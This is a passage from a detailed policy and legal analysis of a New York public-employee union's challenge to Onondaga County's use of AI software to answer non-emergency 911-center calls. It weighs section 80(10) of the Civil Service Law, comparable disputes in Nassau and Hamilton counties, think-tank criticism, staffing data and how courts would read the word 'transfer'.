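CSEA's stated reason for wanting the law was the quality of public services. Terry's *CSEA Support for S.7599-C (Gonzalez) / A. 8295-D (Otis)* (2025), a memorandum the union sent to Senator Gonzalez's office that September, argued that many AI systems are "black boxes" whose decisions even their developers can't explain. Terry wrote that they can amplify bias, make widespread errors, and "lack the judgment, ethics, and accountability required in public service". The memorandum gives no evidence about phone calls. Section 80(10) also has no quality test, so it forbids a transfer however well the tool performs. Terry's argument may explain why legislators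 wanted the law, but CSEA doesn't need it to show that the county broke the law.

Terry also cited a World Economic Forum estimate that automation could take over 20 percent of public sector workers' tasks by 2030. If software took a fifth of each worker's tasks, few would lose their jobs outright, so a law that only prevented layoffs would do little.

The posts could still disappear later through attrition. Paul reported this concern from union sources in *Protecting CUNY jobs from AI*, an article for the Professional Staff Congress, which represents City University of New York staff. The sources said the law protects current employees from layoffs, but employers could still shrink their workforce by not replacing people who leave. AFSCME Local 52 (2026), an Alaska branch of CSEA's parent union, tells members to watch for "vacancies left unfilled" as a sign that AI is coming.

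Onondaga County's 911 center lost 27 of its roughly 145 employees in 2024. At that rate, a one-year hiring freeze would cut the staff by nearly a fifth through attrition alone, though there is no sign that the county plans one. The county is more likely to decide against hiring the 17 extra people Corn's department said it needed, because legislators have less reason to pay for them if software answers many of the routine calls. CSEA could hardly call that displacement, since nobody would have held the jobs.

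Bargaining-unit work can be worth a lot to a union. According to CSEA's *Union gets justice for county workers*, a three-year dispute over subcontracting in Nassau County's social services department ended with 40 promotions and five new hires. That dispute involved a contractor rather than software, but the union had the same interest in keeping work for its members.

CSEA itself has also given overtime as a reason, though in a different case from Nassau County. Lost overtime is a weak basis for a displacement claim under section 80(10), but a union can avoid that problem by objecting to the transfer of the work itself. Whether the tool has reduced overtime in Onondaga County is unknown.

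The tool could weaken the union's bargaining power, though this is an inference. New York forbids public employees to strike, so their unions depend heavily on the employer's duty to negotiate. If the county can move a large share of calls to software without the union's agreement, the union has less to offer in return for better pay or staffing. If the bargaining unit shrank, the union would also collect less in dues.

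Routine calls may also be useful to the staff, though this is another inference. A new call-taker can practice getting an address from someone reporting a parked car, and an experienced one may welcome a call about a barking dog after one about a cardiac arrest. Suppose a third of calls are routine, the tool takes them all and the county eventually cuts the staff by a third. Each remaining call-taker would then answer as many calls as before, but all of them would be emergencies, so each person would handle 50% more emergencies. The county expects the tool to reduce burnout instead, which is plausible if it keeps its current staff.

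Perhaps the best reason to protect duties is that a union can prove a transfer more easily than a displacement. A county can blame an empty post on the budget or a lack of good applicants, and a union would struggle to show that AI was the cause, but phone records can show who or what answered a call. CSEA doesn't seem to have made this argument publicly, but it would explain why a union would want both bans. A rule this simple also stops transfers that would leave the employees better off.

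### The Nassau County charge

CSEA had already fought over automation in Nassau County, on Long Island. On September 26, 2025, its Local 830 filed a charge against the district attorney's office with the Public Employment Relations Board (PERB), the state agency that hears disputes under the Taylor Law. Newsday reported that the union accused the office of giving its members' work to "a robotic process".

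For ten years, according to the charge, union members had done the clerical work of uploading police records, court outcomes and records of what prosecutors had shared with the defense. They usually did this at night and earned overtime for it. A 2019 change in state law had increased the volume of documents and required prosecutors to hand them over much sooner. The office paid more than $440,000 to SVAM, a technology company in Great Neck, between August 2023 and June 2024, according to its spending records.

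Local 830's president, Kris Kalender, told the Long Island Press (2025) that the union had found the office's contracts with the company. He said the contracts described "a bot to do the work that we do". He relied on a clause in the union's own contract that reserves members' work for them rather than subcontractors. The clause dates from around 2021 and does not mention AI.

The clause doesn't clearly fit the facts. The union can argue that the office paid an outside company whose product now does the work, as when an employer hires a subcontractor. The office could reply that it bought a tool, as it might buy a scanner. In its charge, the union conceded that the contract doesn't expressly prohibit the system, but also argued that the office had to negotiate before changing who did the work. The union wants the office to stop using the system for this work and to repay the wages its members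 lost.

The district attorney's office declined to comment to Newsday and referred questions to the county, which did not respond. The union held a "Rally Against the Bot" near the office on October 14, 2025. No decision or settlement had become public by early December 2026.

CSEA couldn't have used the ban on transferring duties when it filed the Nassau charge, because section 80(10) did not yet protect the duties of county employees. The ban might not help the union there even now, because SVAM sells both AI and robotic process automation, software that carries out fixed steps such as copying data from one system to another. If the office bought only the automation software, it could argue that the law's exclusion of basic automation applies. Onondaga County would have a harder time arguing that, because its tool holds conversations.

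### The Hamilton County dispute

Hamilton County, Ohio, which includes Cincinnati, planned to use a tool more like Onondaga's. The AI system, from a company called Aurelian, would answer non-emergency calls to the county's communications center. In June 2026, the union for the center's communications officers sent the county a cease-and-desist letter. The union objected to the "unilateral implementation of this AI software", according to WCPO's *Hamilton County Emergency Communications Center's proposed AI system on hold*. It said the plan altered the terms of its contract, and gave the county until July 7 to drop the plan and negotiate.

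The county put the plan on hold. Its communications director, Andy Knapp, would not discuss the talks with the union, but he defended the idea, saying that any AI would handle only non-emergency calls and would free trained staff for emergencies. It is unclear whether the county later revived the plan.

Aurelian's chief executive, Max Keenan, told WCPO that more than 50 agencies used the company's system and that it had "not taken a single job in the US". Even if he is right, this answers only part of the unions' complaint. His statement would still be true if an agency moved thousands of calls to software and left its next three vacancies unfilled. Keenan also compared 911 staff who handle routine calls to Navy SEALs working as mall cops. A union could take this to mean that much of the job is beneath dispatchers and should go to a machine.

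The Ohio union won a pause without going to court, but it had an advantage that CSEA lacked in October. Hamilton County's system hadn't started taking calls, so the county could wait with little disruption. To pause its tool, Onondaga County would have to give calls back to its staff. In its letter, the Ohio union relied on its contract and demanded to bargain, so a union can challenge such a tool without a statute like New York's.

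### What organized labor wants, and what it accepts

Unions in New York rarely ask public employers to avoid AI altogether. The New York State Assembly's *Assembly Passes First in the Nation Legislation to Provide Oversight and Assessment* includes statements from two union leaders on the first LOADinG Act, which passed in 2024. Mary Sullivan, CSEA's president, said the act would ensure that AI would "supplement, not replace, the public sector workforce". Mario Cilento, president of the state AFL-CIO, accepted AI as "an efficiency tool" for state government so long as it did not replace jobs or human decisions.

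The act's sponsors gave different reasons. Otis called automated decisions and AI "great tools for improving services" that needed guardrails and human control, and Gonzalez spoke of bias and misinformation. Both were mainly concerned with what software might do to the public. Paul quotes later remarks in which Gonzalez described the law's labor protections and spoke of employees at risk of displacement. CSEA can draw little from these statements to explain why the legislature also banned the transfer of duties.

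The Public Employees Federation (PEF), which represents the state's professional and technical employees, comes closer to defending duties. In the union's *Statement on passage of the LOADinG Act* (2024), PEF president Wayne Spence credited Hochul with balancing "all of the promise of artificial intelligence" against the role of the employees who deliver services. He told a union conference in June 2026 that AI should augment members' work, "not diminish or replace it" (PEF, 2026), and work can diminish without anyone losing a job. PEF also said it wanted AI used efficiently, with human controls.

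DC 37, a union of New York City employees, sets a similar limit. Rodriguez's *Making AI Work for Labor* says the union accepts AI as a supportive tool but objects when it threatens to replace union jobs or "severely impact workers' job duties". Its executive director, Henry Garrido, told a state Senate committee in January 2026 that AI was deskilling city workers by leaving them with less use for their expertise. He also said that a contractor's AI program had wrongly processed over 30,000 cases, and that his members had worked overtime to correct them.

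Secrecy is also a common complaint. NYSUT (2025), the state teachers' union, supported the second LOADinG Act partly because governments often use AI without oversight and without telling the people affected. This complaint is weaker against Onondaga County because its officials discussed the tool at public meetings for more than a year.

Several unions care as much about negotiating the use of AI as about the technology itself. Kalender told the Long Island Press that AI "could be a useful tool" but "should be negotiated", and that it must not replace people doing the work now. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the national federation AFL-CIO, similarly describes a future where technology makes work "better and safer" if workers have a say in its development and bargain over its use.

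CSEA's suit reportedly fits the unions' slogan, "supplement, not replace," because it doesn't challenge the software that transcribes and summarizes calls for an employee. The call-answering tool is a harder case, which the slogan doesn't settle, because the tool replaces an employee on one call but may help her by freeing her for another. Section 80(10) is stricter than the slogan because it concerns the duty that moved, regardless of whether the staff are better off overall.

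### A year's notice before buying AI

A bill now in the legislature would instead make employers negotiate. Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced S10025 in April 2026. The official summary in BillTrack50's *NY S10025* (2026) refers to "state-level public employers". But the bill's text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the civil service law* (2026), defines a public employer to include counties, cities, towns, villages, school districts and public libraries.

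The employer would have to notify the union at least 12 months before it began to buy or deploy AI that changes the nature of employees' work, requires training, or eliminates jobs or job functions. The notice would have to include an analysis of the effects on workers, including any whom the technology might partly displace, the gaps in their skills, and the budget for retraining. The employer would then have to bargain over the purchase, the product's introduction, and plans to move and train the affected staff.

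Even a request for information, in which an employer asks vendors what they sell, would count as the start of a purchase. Onondaga County had chosen Prepared by June 2025, so under this rule it would have had to notify CSEA by June 2024 at the latest. Because AI products change within months, a county that waited a year might finish bargaining over a product that the vendor had already replaced. But the union would learn of a tool while the county could still choose another one or none.

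S10025 would not stop the county from transferring duties, and it preserves employees' rights under other laws. If both laws were in force, a county would have to bargain over a tool and still obey section 80(10). But the bill has no expiry date, so it could matter more after July 2028, when the current ban is due to end.

A Senate committee sent the bill to the Internet and Technology Committee on May 18, 2026. Smith Moses (2026), a site that tracks legislation, lists it as still there, with Assemblymember Harry Bronson's matching bill in an Assembly committee. Hinchey and Bronson also sponsor a milder bill, which would make employers with 50 or more workers report each year on how AI affects their workforce. The New York State AFL-CIO endorsed the milder bill in its May *Legislative Alert* (2026), partly because it would show when AI had contributed to layoffs.

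## The county's case for keeping the tool

Onondaga County officials made their case for the tool before CSEA sued, so they explained why they wanted it but didn't address section 80(10). They said the center takes almost 200,000 non-emergency calls a year and is short-staffed. A call-taker handling a parking complaint can't answer a 911 call at the same time, so having software take the complaint frees a trained person for emergencies such as heart attacks.

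Oneida County gave the same reason for buying Prepared's assistant. Its county executive, Anthony Picente, told WRVO that 911 operators shouldn't have to deal with routine questions because their job is to handle emergencies.

The tool also extends the Onondaga center's existing practice of diverting some calls. The center already sends some minor medical calls to a nurse and some mental health calls to crisis counselors, and Corn presented the AI to legislators alongside those programs. However, a caller sent to a nurse still talks to a human.

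The county's other argument is about burnout. Sayles told Central Current that call-takers work "day after day with the stress that there is zero room for error". According to the Onondaga County Legislature's October 2025 minutes, Corn said people eventually burn out if they spend 85 percent or more of their time on calls. The minutes don't show whether her staff reach that level. The concern seems genuine, since the center had also sought a state mental health grant, was considering a quiet room and was close to getting a therapy dog.

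Corn added that time spent on calls matters as much as how serious the calls are. The tool reduces that time but makes the average remaining call more serious. Call-takers would feel relief only if they got some of the freed time as a pause between calls.

### The answering-time target

In June 2025 the center's leaders told legislators that the tool would help with "90/10s," the center's target of answering 90 percent of calls within ten seconds. The center also aims to answer 95 percent within 20 seconds.

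The Onondaga County Department of Emergency Communications' *Annual Report* for 2024 shows that staff narrowly missed both targets, with 87.4 and 94.7 percent. They didn't reach the ten-second target of 90 percent in any month. The best month was February, at 89.4 percent, and the worst were September and October, at 84.9. To meet that target for the year, they would have had to answer about 11,900 more calls within ten seconds, or about 33 a day.

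Routine calls affect the target because the same call-takers serve all callers. If ten-digit calls get equal priority, someone reporting a lost dog could be ahead of someone reporting a fire. Callers wait only when every call-taker is busy, and a small drop in calls can make that happen much less often.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that eight call-takers are on duty, that 100 calls arrive at random over an hour, and that each call takes three minutes on average. At a typical moment, five of the eight are on the phone. The Erlang C formula, which call centers commonly use to plan staffing, then gives these results if nobody hangs up:

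| Call-takers | Calls per hour | Answered within ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 | 86% |
| 8, with the tool taking a tenth of the calls | 90 | 91% |
| 8, with the tool taking a third of the calls | 67 | 98% |
| 9, without the tool | 100 | 94% |

The county has a good theoretical case. Even a tool that completed one call in ten could help a center like this one exceed the target. A ninth call-taker would help slightly more, but keeping one more seat filled day and night takes almost five full-time employees.

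The county's figures fit a shortage of staff better than an excess of routine calls. In July 2024 the center counted 42,575 calls and answered 88.4 percent of them in time. In October it had about 4,000 fewer calls but answered a smaller share in time. The most likely explanation is that fewer people were on duty, though the department doesn't give one. Between 2022 and 2024, calls on the ten-digit lines also fell by 4 percent, and calls on the information line fell by a third. Over the same period, the number of callers who hung up before anyone answered rose from 23,134 to 34,307. Some of those were surely accidental calls from mobile phones, but people also hang up when they have to wait.

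The target could be a misleading way to judge the tool. The 2024 percentages cover 450,505 calls, about 59,000 more than the center received on 911, so they must include other kinds of calls. If the county counts calls that the software answers instantly, its score will improve even if no one with an emergency gets a faster answer. A fair comparison would use only 911 calls.

The department may already meet the target for emergency calls. Its figure of 91 percent answered within ten seconds is for those calls, which would mean that most of the slow answers were on other lines. But for both percentages to be right, staff would have had to answer only about 63 percent of the other calls within ten seconds. That rate is hard to reconcile with giving ten-digit calls equal priority.

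### How short of staff is the center?

Officials' statements about staffing changed within a year. The center's 15 vacancies at the end of 2024 were about 11 percent of its positions, if all were full-time. By October 2025, Corn was calling staffing "almost full", though 17 people short of a national standard. A few months later, she and Sayles told Central Current that the center had a significant staffing shortage.

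The two officials may have been referring to the shortfall against that standard, or people may have left again over the winter. Neither gave Central Current a number of vacancies, so the evidence for a shortage is stronger when staffing is measured against the standard than against the county's own budget.

The October minutes attribute the standard to the "Armed Forces Career Office (AFCO)". This is almost certainly a mistake for APCO, the Association of Public-Safety Communications Officials, which certifies the center's training program. Corn said the standard matches staffing to population and call volume, among other things. The estimate of 17 extra people should therefore shrink if software takes a large share of the calls. The county can argue that it needs either the tool or the extra people, but claiming to need the tool and all 17 people would count the same calls twice.

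Turnover supports the county's case better than vacancies do. Of the 27 employees who left in 2024, 18 resigned, six retired and the department dismissed three. It hired 26 people that year, but eight were gone by December. Two of them resigned during classroom training and six failed some part of the training. If those eight are among the 27, the center lost 19 established employees and gained 18 new ones. A class of eight was supposed to fill every funded position in fall 2025. If its members had left at the same rate as the 2024 hires, five or six would have stayed, leaving two or three of the eight vacancies open.

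New staff also take a long time to train. The 26 recruits spent almost 15,300 hours in training, an average of nearly 590 each. During on-the-job training, an experienced employee must sit beside the recruit, so two people do one person's work.

Corn said that overtime had been higher since the pandemic and blamed understaffing. But the center's leaders had told legislators in June that overtime looked high because staff were doubled up during training, and the department expected to exceed its 2025 personnel budget because it kept hiring. Some of the overtime may therefore come from training new hires to fix the shortage. Corn expected at least one more year of costly training and said her department was still analyzing the causes. The minutes give no total for overtime hours or spending.

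Neighboring Cayuga County has published such a figure, and its shortage looks worse. According to *Cayuga County 911 dispatchers face double shifts as another employee resigns* (2026), a local news report from October, the county's 911 center logged 311 hours of overtime in about two weeks, roughly the hours of four full-time employees. The center had begun scheduling 16-hour double shifts because nobody else was available. Only one of its four supervising dispatcher positions was filled when legislators discussed the problem in September.

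The legislators in Cayuga talked mostly about pay and retention, though they had put off a raise for supervisors. Mark Strong, the chair of the public safety committee, pointed out that a new dispatcher needs a year to 15 months to qualify, so replacing experienced people with recruits is a poor solution. His point suggests that Onondaga County should spend money on keeping its staff, for example through better pay. But it also supports the county's case for the tool, because hiring can't bring quick relief, whereas Corn expected to have the tool ready within months.

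Staffing problems are common at 911 centers. In a 2025 survey reported by Police1, 74 percent of centers had open positions, down from 82 percent a year earlier, and burnout had replaced recruitment as the top concern. One of the survey's two publishers was Carbyne, whose phone system Onondaga County plans to buy, so it had a commercial interest in the subject. Staff shortages have also become a standard reason for buying this kind of software. CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* describes a center in Lake County, Indiana, that bought it while critically short of staff.

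Onondaga County probably had motives besides staffing. Corn told legislators that the purchase fit the county executive's initiative to adopt AI, and Sayles said the county was "constantly evaluating opportunities to integrate AI" into its operations.

### How much work the tool could save

The county has not published an estimate of the working time the tool saves, but a rough one is possible. If a non-emergency call takes a person two minutes, including typing, and a full-time employee works 1,800 hours a year, all 200,000 calls would take about 6,667 hours, or 3.7 full-time posts. The tool transfers some calls to humans, so the table also shows smaller shares. The last column charges the whole $350,000 contract for 2026 to the calls the tool completes.

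| Calls the tool completes in a year | Staff hours saved | Full-time posts | Contract cost per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66,667 (a third) | 2,222 | 1.2 | $5.25 |
| 100,000 (half) | 3,333 | 1.9 | $3.50 |
| 200,000 (all) | 6,667 | 3.7 | $1.75 |

The cost per call is an upper bound because the contract also pays for transcription, summaries and the quality-assurance program.

Two minutes is an assumption, and the savings in staff time would double if calls took four. They are unlikely to average much more than that. The center's busiest employee answered 16,358 calls in 2024, which over 1,800 hours leaves 6.6 minutes per call, emergencies and idle time included. (Someone who worked a lot of overtime would have had a little longer.)

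The table may also overstate how much the tool helps the people who answer 911. When someone dials 911 about a barking dog, a call-taker still has to answer, recognize the call as routine and transfer it. Before the tool, a colleague on the information line took over from there, so the tool saves that colleague's time. It spares call-takers the whole conversation only on calls that reach it directly. If it completed all 86,697 ten-digit calls from 2024, at two minutes each, it would save about 2,900 hours, or 1.6 posts.

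Whether the tool is cheaper than hiring depends on how many calls it completes and how long they last. The Onondaga County Legislature's minutes for June 2025 show a budget of $115,000 for a new senior probation officer, which is a rough guide to the cost of an employee, though a call-taker probably costs less. The contract costs as much as three employees at that price. To save that much labor, the tool would have to complete about 164,000 two-minute calls a year, or 82,000 four-minute calls. In the least favorable row of the table, the county pays about $158 for each hour of staff time the tool frees.

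These savings would not appear in the county's accounts anyway, because officials say AI isn't replacing anyone. The county pays for the software on top of its payroll, and in return its call-takers have more time for other calls. That can still be a good bargain if the software frees up time when every call-taker is busy. It answers calls at 11 p.m. on a holiday weekend without anyone working a double shift, and a yearly average doesn't show how valuable that is.

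By these figures, the tool can't replace the hiring that Corn's department wanted. Seventeen more employees at $115,000 each would cost almost $2 million a year, far more than the $350,000 for the tool. But even if the tool completed every non-emergency call, it would do the work of fewer than four of those employees, or between seven and eight if calls took four minutes.

The county could also staff a separate desk for routine calls with people who would need less training than call-takers. By the same arithmetic, the desk would need about four full-time employees, or more to cover nights and weekends properly. This would relieve call-takers without AI, but the county would have to find and pay the extra staff.

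### The think tanks' case against the ban

Two think tanks, the Empire Center and the Manhattan Institute, have argued more broadly that the law stops government from getting most of the benefits of AI by barring transfers of duties. Onondaga officials did not make this argument when they presented the tool. The think tanks' views aren't entirely independent, since Ken Girardin criticized the original LOADinG Act as an analyst at the Empire Center and has since moved to the Manhattan Institute.

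The Manhattan Institute argues that AI saves the most when it takes over routine work such as intake, triage and first drafts. To get those savings, an agency has to change who does the work, which the law forbids. The think tank rejects a milder interpretation, under which agencies could automate gradually as people leave, because the ban protects the work itself. An agency therefore can't reorganize the work around a vacancy while other employees still do it.

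It also expects the law to discourage uses that may be legal. No court or agency had interpreted the law's key terms when the brief appeared. A manager who misreads them faces a dispute with the union, while the benefits of a successful tool are spread thinly across the public, so managers will tend to avoid anything that affects work assignments. Because the protections are in a statute, a union can't give them up in bargaining as it could a contract clause. In Onondaga County, that could prevent the union from accepting the tool in return for better pay or more staff, though a union that liked such a deal would have little reason to sue.

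In December 2024, the Empire Center based its case on the history of office work. New York State had about 43,400 clerical employees in 1988 and about 14,700 in 2023. Word processing and other technology replaced most of the state's 4,600 senior stenographers. More recently, automated tolling replaced about 2,000 toll collectors at three authorities, which the think tank says also improved safety, air quality and travel times. Few people would want to reverse these changes, which a strict ban on moving work to machines might have prevented.

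Some of this criticism no longer applies, because the Empire Center was writing about the original act, before the legislature excluded basic automation. The current law probably wouldn't have protected the stenographers' jobs from the word processor. Toll collectors are a harder case because automated tolling can involve cameras that read license plates, and the definition includes computer vision.

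The best reply to the Manhattan Institute is its own evidence. The institute cites a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose productivity rose by 14 percent with an AI assistant, an experiment in which AI cut the time spent on routine writing by about 40 percent, and a British trial in which civil servants reported saving 26 minutes a day. In all three, people kept their jobs and duties and used AI to work faster. Onondaga County's transcription software is used the same way, and CSEA reportedly isn't challenging it. The evidence shows that government could gain a lot from AI without handing whole tasks over to it.

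One of the think tank's estimates bears more directly on full automation. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute judged 84 percent of the British central government's complex but repetitive transactions to be highly automatable, about 143 million a year. But this is an estimate of what software could do, and the accompanying figure of 1,200 working years saved assumes that automation saves only one minute per transaction.

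Software can also take calls that nobody was answering. Suffolk County, on Long Island, tried an AI agent on calls to its consumer affairs office. According to Newsday, a county official said the agent cut calls going to voicemail or other automated responses by about half and resolved some 200 calls a week by itself. A ban on transferring existing duties may still allow much of that benefit if no employee would have answered those calls. Onondaga County can't make that argument about its routine calls, because its staff were answering them.

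That makes the center a better example for the think tanks than most of the ones they use. The tool takes over whole calls from trained employees who have more urgent work, and there are no known layoffs. But the county would have to be careful about repeating the think tanks' argument in court. The Manhattan Institute objects to the law because it believes the law forbids transfers of this kind, and CSEA agrees that it does.

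## Whether the law forbids this use of AI

If the tool answers the ten-digit lines by itself, as the county planned, the wording of section 80(10) favors the union. The county's best arguments concern the word "transfer", which the law doesn't define. Those arguments would be much stronger if the tool answered only the calls that staff couldn't get to.

Police1 reported only the core of CSEA's claim, and the county's legal answer is unknown. This report therefore infers the more detailed arguments on both sides from the statute's wording. Neither party is known to have made them, though some build on county officials' public statements before the suit.

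A judge would also have no precedent to follow. The Manhattan Institute searched court and PERB decisions and found no disputes under the act. The judge would have to start from the general rules that New York courts use for any statute.

### How New York courts interpret statutes

The Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, interprets a statute by starting with its text. In *Majewski v. Broadalbin-Perth Central School District* (1998), which concerned whether a workers' compensation reform applied to pending lawsuits, the court called the text the clearest indicator of what the legislature intended. If the words have a definite meaning that is neither absurd nor contradictory, judges may not add to or subtract from that meaning.

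The court applied this firmly in *Raritan Development Corp. v. Silva* (1997). New York City's zoning rules limited a building's floor area but didn't count cellars towards it. City officials wanted to count cellars that people would live in, but the court refused because the rules excluded cellars whatever their use.

Some narrower rules could also matter in Onondaga County:

- **Headings.** Under *Squadrito v. Griebsch* (1956), a heading can help to explain a doubtful provision but can't limit clear words in the body of the statute.
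- **Legislative history.** In *Riley v. County of Broome* (2000), a case about a street sweeper, the court said that history may be relevant even when the words are clear.
- **Redundancy.** Courts avoid a reading that makes part of a statute superfluous, as the court explained in *Branford House v. Michetti* (1993).
- **Neighboring words.** In *State v. Mobil Oil Corp.* (1976), the court read "arrangement" narrowly in the state's antitrust law because it appeared alongside words such as "contract" and "agreement".
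- **Absurd results.** Courts should avoid these, according to *Long v. State* (2006), but a harsh result isn't necessarily absurd. The claimant in that case wanted compensation for a wrongful conviction. He lost because the statute required him to verify his claim personally and his lawyer had done it for him.

### Whether the tool is an "artificial intelligence system"

The county would win outright if its tool fell outside the definition that section 80(10) borrows from the State Technology Law. The county might argue that the definition doesn't cover its software because it comes from a section on an inventory of state agencies' software. But the definition describes what a system does, regardless of who owns it. The legislature also kept the borrowed definition when it added counties to the ban, which would make no sense if no county system could meet it.

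The county has a slightly stronger argument under the exclusion for rule-based software. A list of emergency words that triggers a transfer to a human works much like "If This Then That" systems, which the New York State Senate's copy of the definition gives as an example of excluded software. But the tool also holds conversations, which requires the kind of language processing that the definition expressly covers, and a court would presumably look at the whole system rather than its simplest part.

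It is harder to say whether the tool may "directly impact the public", as the definition requires. The county could argue that the tool never influences an emergency, because it handles only calls that have nothing to do with public safety, such as a complaint about a barking dog, and hands any others over to humans.

The union has a good answer for the ten-digit lines. People sometimes report emergencies on them, and with direct routing the tool determines whether those callers reach a human, which can affect how an emergency turns out. The definition also covers effects on the public's "welfare, or rights", so the union need not show a danger to life. For example, a resident whose driveway is blocked has some interest in whether the complaint reaches the police.

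The county's argument for the tool makes its legal position harder to defend. Officials promoted the tool as a way to answer emergency calls faster, and Oneida County (2026) similarly said its own Prepared systems would help residents get help "as quickly and effectively as possible". If the tool does speed up emergency answering, it has a material effect on "the functioning of emergency services", one of the statute's examples.

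The statute's text strongly favors the union on whether the tool has a direct impact. The county could argue that faster 911 answering is only an indirect benefit, but the statute defines the whole phrase, and the definition includes systems that "meaningfully influence the outcome" of the listed activities. To win on this point, the county would have to play down that benefit, which was its main reason for buying the tool.

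### Whether answering these calls was an existing duty

Onondaga County's answers to residents' questions are good evidence for the union. In them, the county says that calls to the police departments' non-emergency numbers "are answered by the exact same 911 call-taker" as emergency calls, and it calls the colleague who took requests for information an "information call-taker".

The county could argue that helping these callers was a courtesy rather than a duty. According to the same page, people with a question should look up the proper number themselves, such as the jail's or the dog warden's, and staff would "attempt to assist" those who called the center anyway. But the statute protects "functions currently performed" as well as duties, and staff assigned by the county performed this one, even if residents should have called someone else.

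A better argument for the county is that the union defines the duty too narrowly. If the duty is "answering calls to the 911 center", employees still perform it. The union would define it as handling non-emergency calls, and software may now do most of that work. The statute has no test for how broadly to define a duty, so the result can depend heavily on which definition a court chooses.

The wording suggests that the legislature meant the smaller unit, something less than a whole job. The clause on job losses refers to a "position", while the next clause refers to "duties and functions". Under the county's description, the county could have software answer nine in ten calls without transferring any duty, as long as a person answered the rest.

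The county might also say the tool does new work. For example, it texts callers afterward, and nothing in the minutes suggests that call-takers did. The repeal of the clause on future duties probably protects the text messages, but it doesn't protect the conversations, because employees were already finding out what callers wanted and giving answers or taking complaints before the tool did.

### What "currently" refers to

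The ban covers duties "currently performed" by employees, but the law doesn't specify which date "currently" refers to. It might be the day the ban took effect for counties, the day the tool started taking calls, or the day a judge decides the case.

The last reading can't be right. Once software has taken over a call, employees no longer perform that work, so every completed transfer would become legal and the ban would forbid almost nothing. To argue for this reading, a county would have to ask the court to accept the kind of contradiction that judges should avoid under New York's rules.

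Both of the other dates are plausible. For the earlier one, the county could cite *Carcieri v. Salazar* (2009), in which the US Supreme Court held that "now" in a 1934 law meant 1934. That decision doesn't bind New York courts interpreting a New York statute, but its reasoning is easy to apply to "currently". The later date fits the clause's focus on what the use of AI may "result in", which suggests a comparison with what employees were doing just before the AI was introduced.

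The choice of date would matter in other cases. If a county opened a storm-damage line in 2027, staffed it for six months and then switched it to AI, it would violate the ban only under the launch-date reading. If a county instead closed an old information line and reopened it with AI six months later, it might avoid the ban under the launch-date reading, because nobody was performing the work on the day the software started. Avoiding the ban this way would be harder under the effective-date reading.

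The result is the same under either date in Onondaga County, because employees were answering routine calls on both. The county could argue from timing only if the tool had taken over real calls before the ban covered counties, in December 2025 or, ignoring retroactivity, February 2026. There is no sign that it had. According to the Onondaga County Legislature's October 2025 minutes, the tool was still months from completion, and the following spring NCC News was still describing live transcription as the first phase.

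The same question would arise if the county later expanded the tool. If the tool began with parking complaints and the county added noise complaints months later, employees would have been handling noise complaints until then. Each addition could be a separate transfer, so using the tool early for one type of call wouldn't excuse adding others later.

The word "existing" might narrow the ban further. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2026), the bill that added counties, also protects employees of the state and city universities, but for them it bans the transfer of "duties and functions currently performed", without the word "existing". The county could argue that the extra word in the county clause must add something to the meaning, perhaps a requirement that the duty existed when the law took effect and that employees still performed it when the AI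 arrived. Routine calls meet both conditions. The difference in wording may also be accidental, since the same bill protects the staff of one kind of education board by referring to the employees of another.

### What counts as a transfer

The county says AI is "not replacing human beings," and it could argue that no transfer takes place unless someone loses a job or hours. The *Mobil Oil* rule about neighboring words offers some support. The other items in the paragraph, such as discharge, displacement and the impairment of contracts, all harm employees, so "transfer" may mean a harmful transfer too.

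But the clause on displacement already covers lost jobs, hours, wages and benefits. If the separate clause on transfers applied only when a transfer caused one of these losses, it would add little or nothing, and courts should avoid that reading under *Branford House*. The union clearly has the stronger textual argument on this point.

The county has a stronger argument about partial transfers. The clause on displacement includes "partial displacement", while the clause on transfers doesn't mention partial ones. On this argument, the legislature knew how to cover a partial loss, so by leaving the word out it limited the ban on transfers to cases where employees give up a duty completely. Onondaga's call-takers still answer the calls that the tool escalates and routine calls that come in on 911.

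Other parts of the Civil Service Law give this some support. In the New York State Senate's copy of section 80, the first subdivision refers to employees who moved from one government to another "upon the transfer of functions". Section 70 has rules for moving employees when a function passes between public bodies. In both sections, a transfer of functions means one body takes over a whole activity from another. If "transfer" has the same meaning in the AI subdivision, splitting phone work between software and employees might not count as a transfer.

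The union can answer that section 80(10) protects duties as well as functions, and that an employee can lose one duty and keep the others. The word "partial" was more necessary in the first clause, because people usually think of displacement as losing a whole job. A job consists of many duties, so a ban on transferring duties covers part of a job even without the word "partial". If the ban applied only to complete handovers, an employer could also avoid it easily by leaving a few calls a day with a human.

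Section 80(10) doesn't require a union to show that its members did the work exclusively. It protects duties performed "by employees of" a county, and its clause on transfers doesn't mention bargaining units. The county could still ask the court to require exclusivity, as PERB generally does when an employer moves work out of a bargaining unit, and then look for others who handled routine calls, such as police desk officers. But PERB's test, which comes from its 1985 *Niagara Frontier Transportation Authority* decision, is for deciding when the Taylor Law requires an employer to negotiate.

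The most sensible definition of a transfer is based on responsibility, because a duty is something a person is answerable for. On this reading, a duty has been transferred when employees are no longer responsible for work that used to be theirs, even if they keep similar work. Software that helps an employee with a call doesn't transfer the duty, because the employee is still responsible for the call.

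The clearest transfer under this definition may be on the information line, where the software takes a colleague's place. The Onondaga County Legislature's June 2025 minutes use the word "transferred", but it refers to the phone call rather than the duty, so the match with the statute's wording proves little.

### A ban on transfers in a section about layoffs

Section 80's heading is "Suspension or demotion upon the abolition or reduction of positions". The county could argue from this heading that the whole section, including the AI subdivision, applies only when a government cuts jobs. On that reading, the ban would not apply, because no one is known to have lost a position in Onondaga County.

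Under *Squadrito*, this argument is weak unless the county first shows that the text is unclear. The surrounding subdivisions also give the argument little support. The layoff rules apply only when a government has abolished or reduced positions "because of economy, consolidation or abolition of functions" or for another reason, but the AI subdivision has no such condition. It also protects bargaining relationships between unions and employers, which a county can damage without laying anyone off.

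The 2026 bill gives another reason to doubt that the ban on transferring duties applies only when there is a layoff. The bill put the same ban into several sections of the Education Law. Some of those sections are about abolishing positions, but others set out the general powers of the boards that run community colleges, the city university and regional school services. It would be strange if identical words protected county employees only when there was a layoff but protected community college employees without one.

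The legislative history supports the same reading. The ban was originally in the State Technology Law, far from any layoff rules. According to the Manhattan Institute, the sponsor's memorandum described the move to section 80 as codifying labor protections related to the adoption of AI. That phrase is broad enough to include protections for workers' duties. The sponsors' public statements provide little further evidence.

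### Whether the union's reading would ban too much

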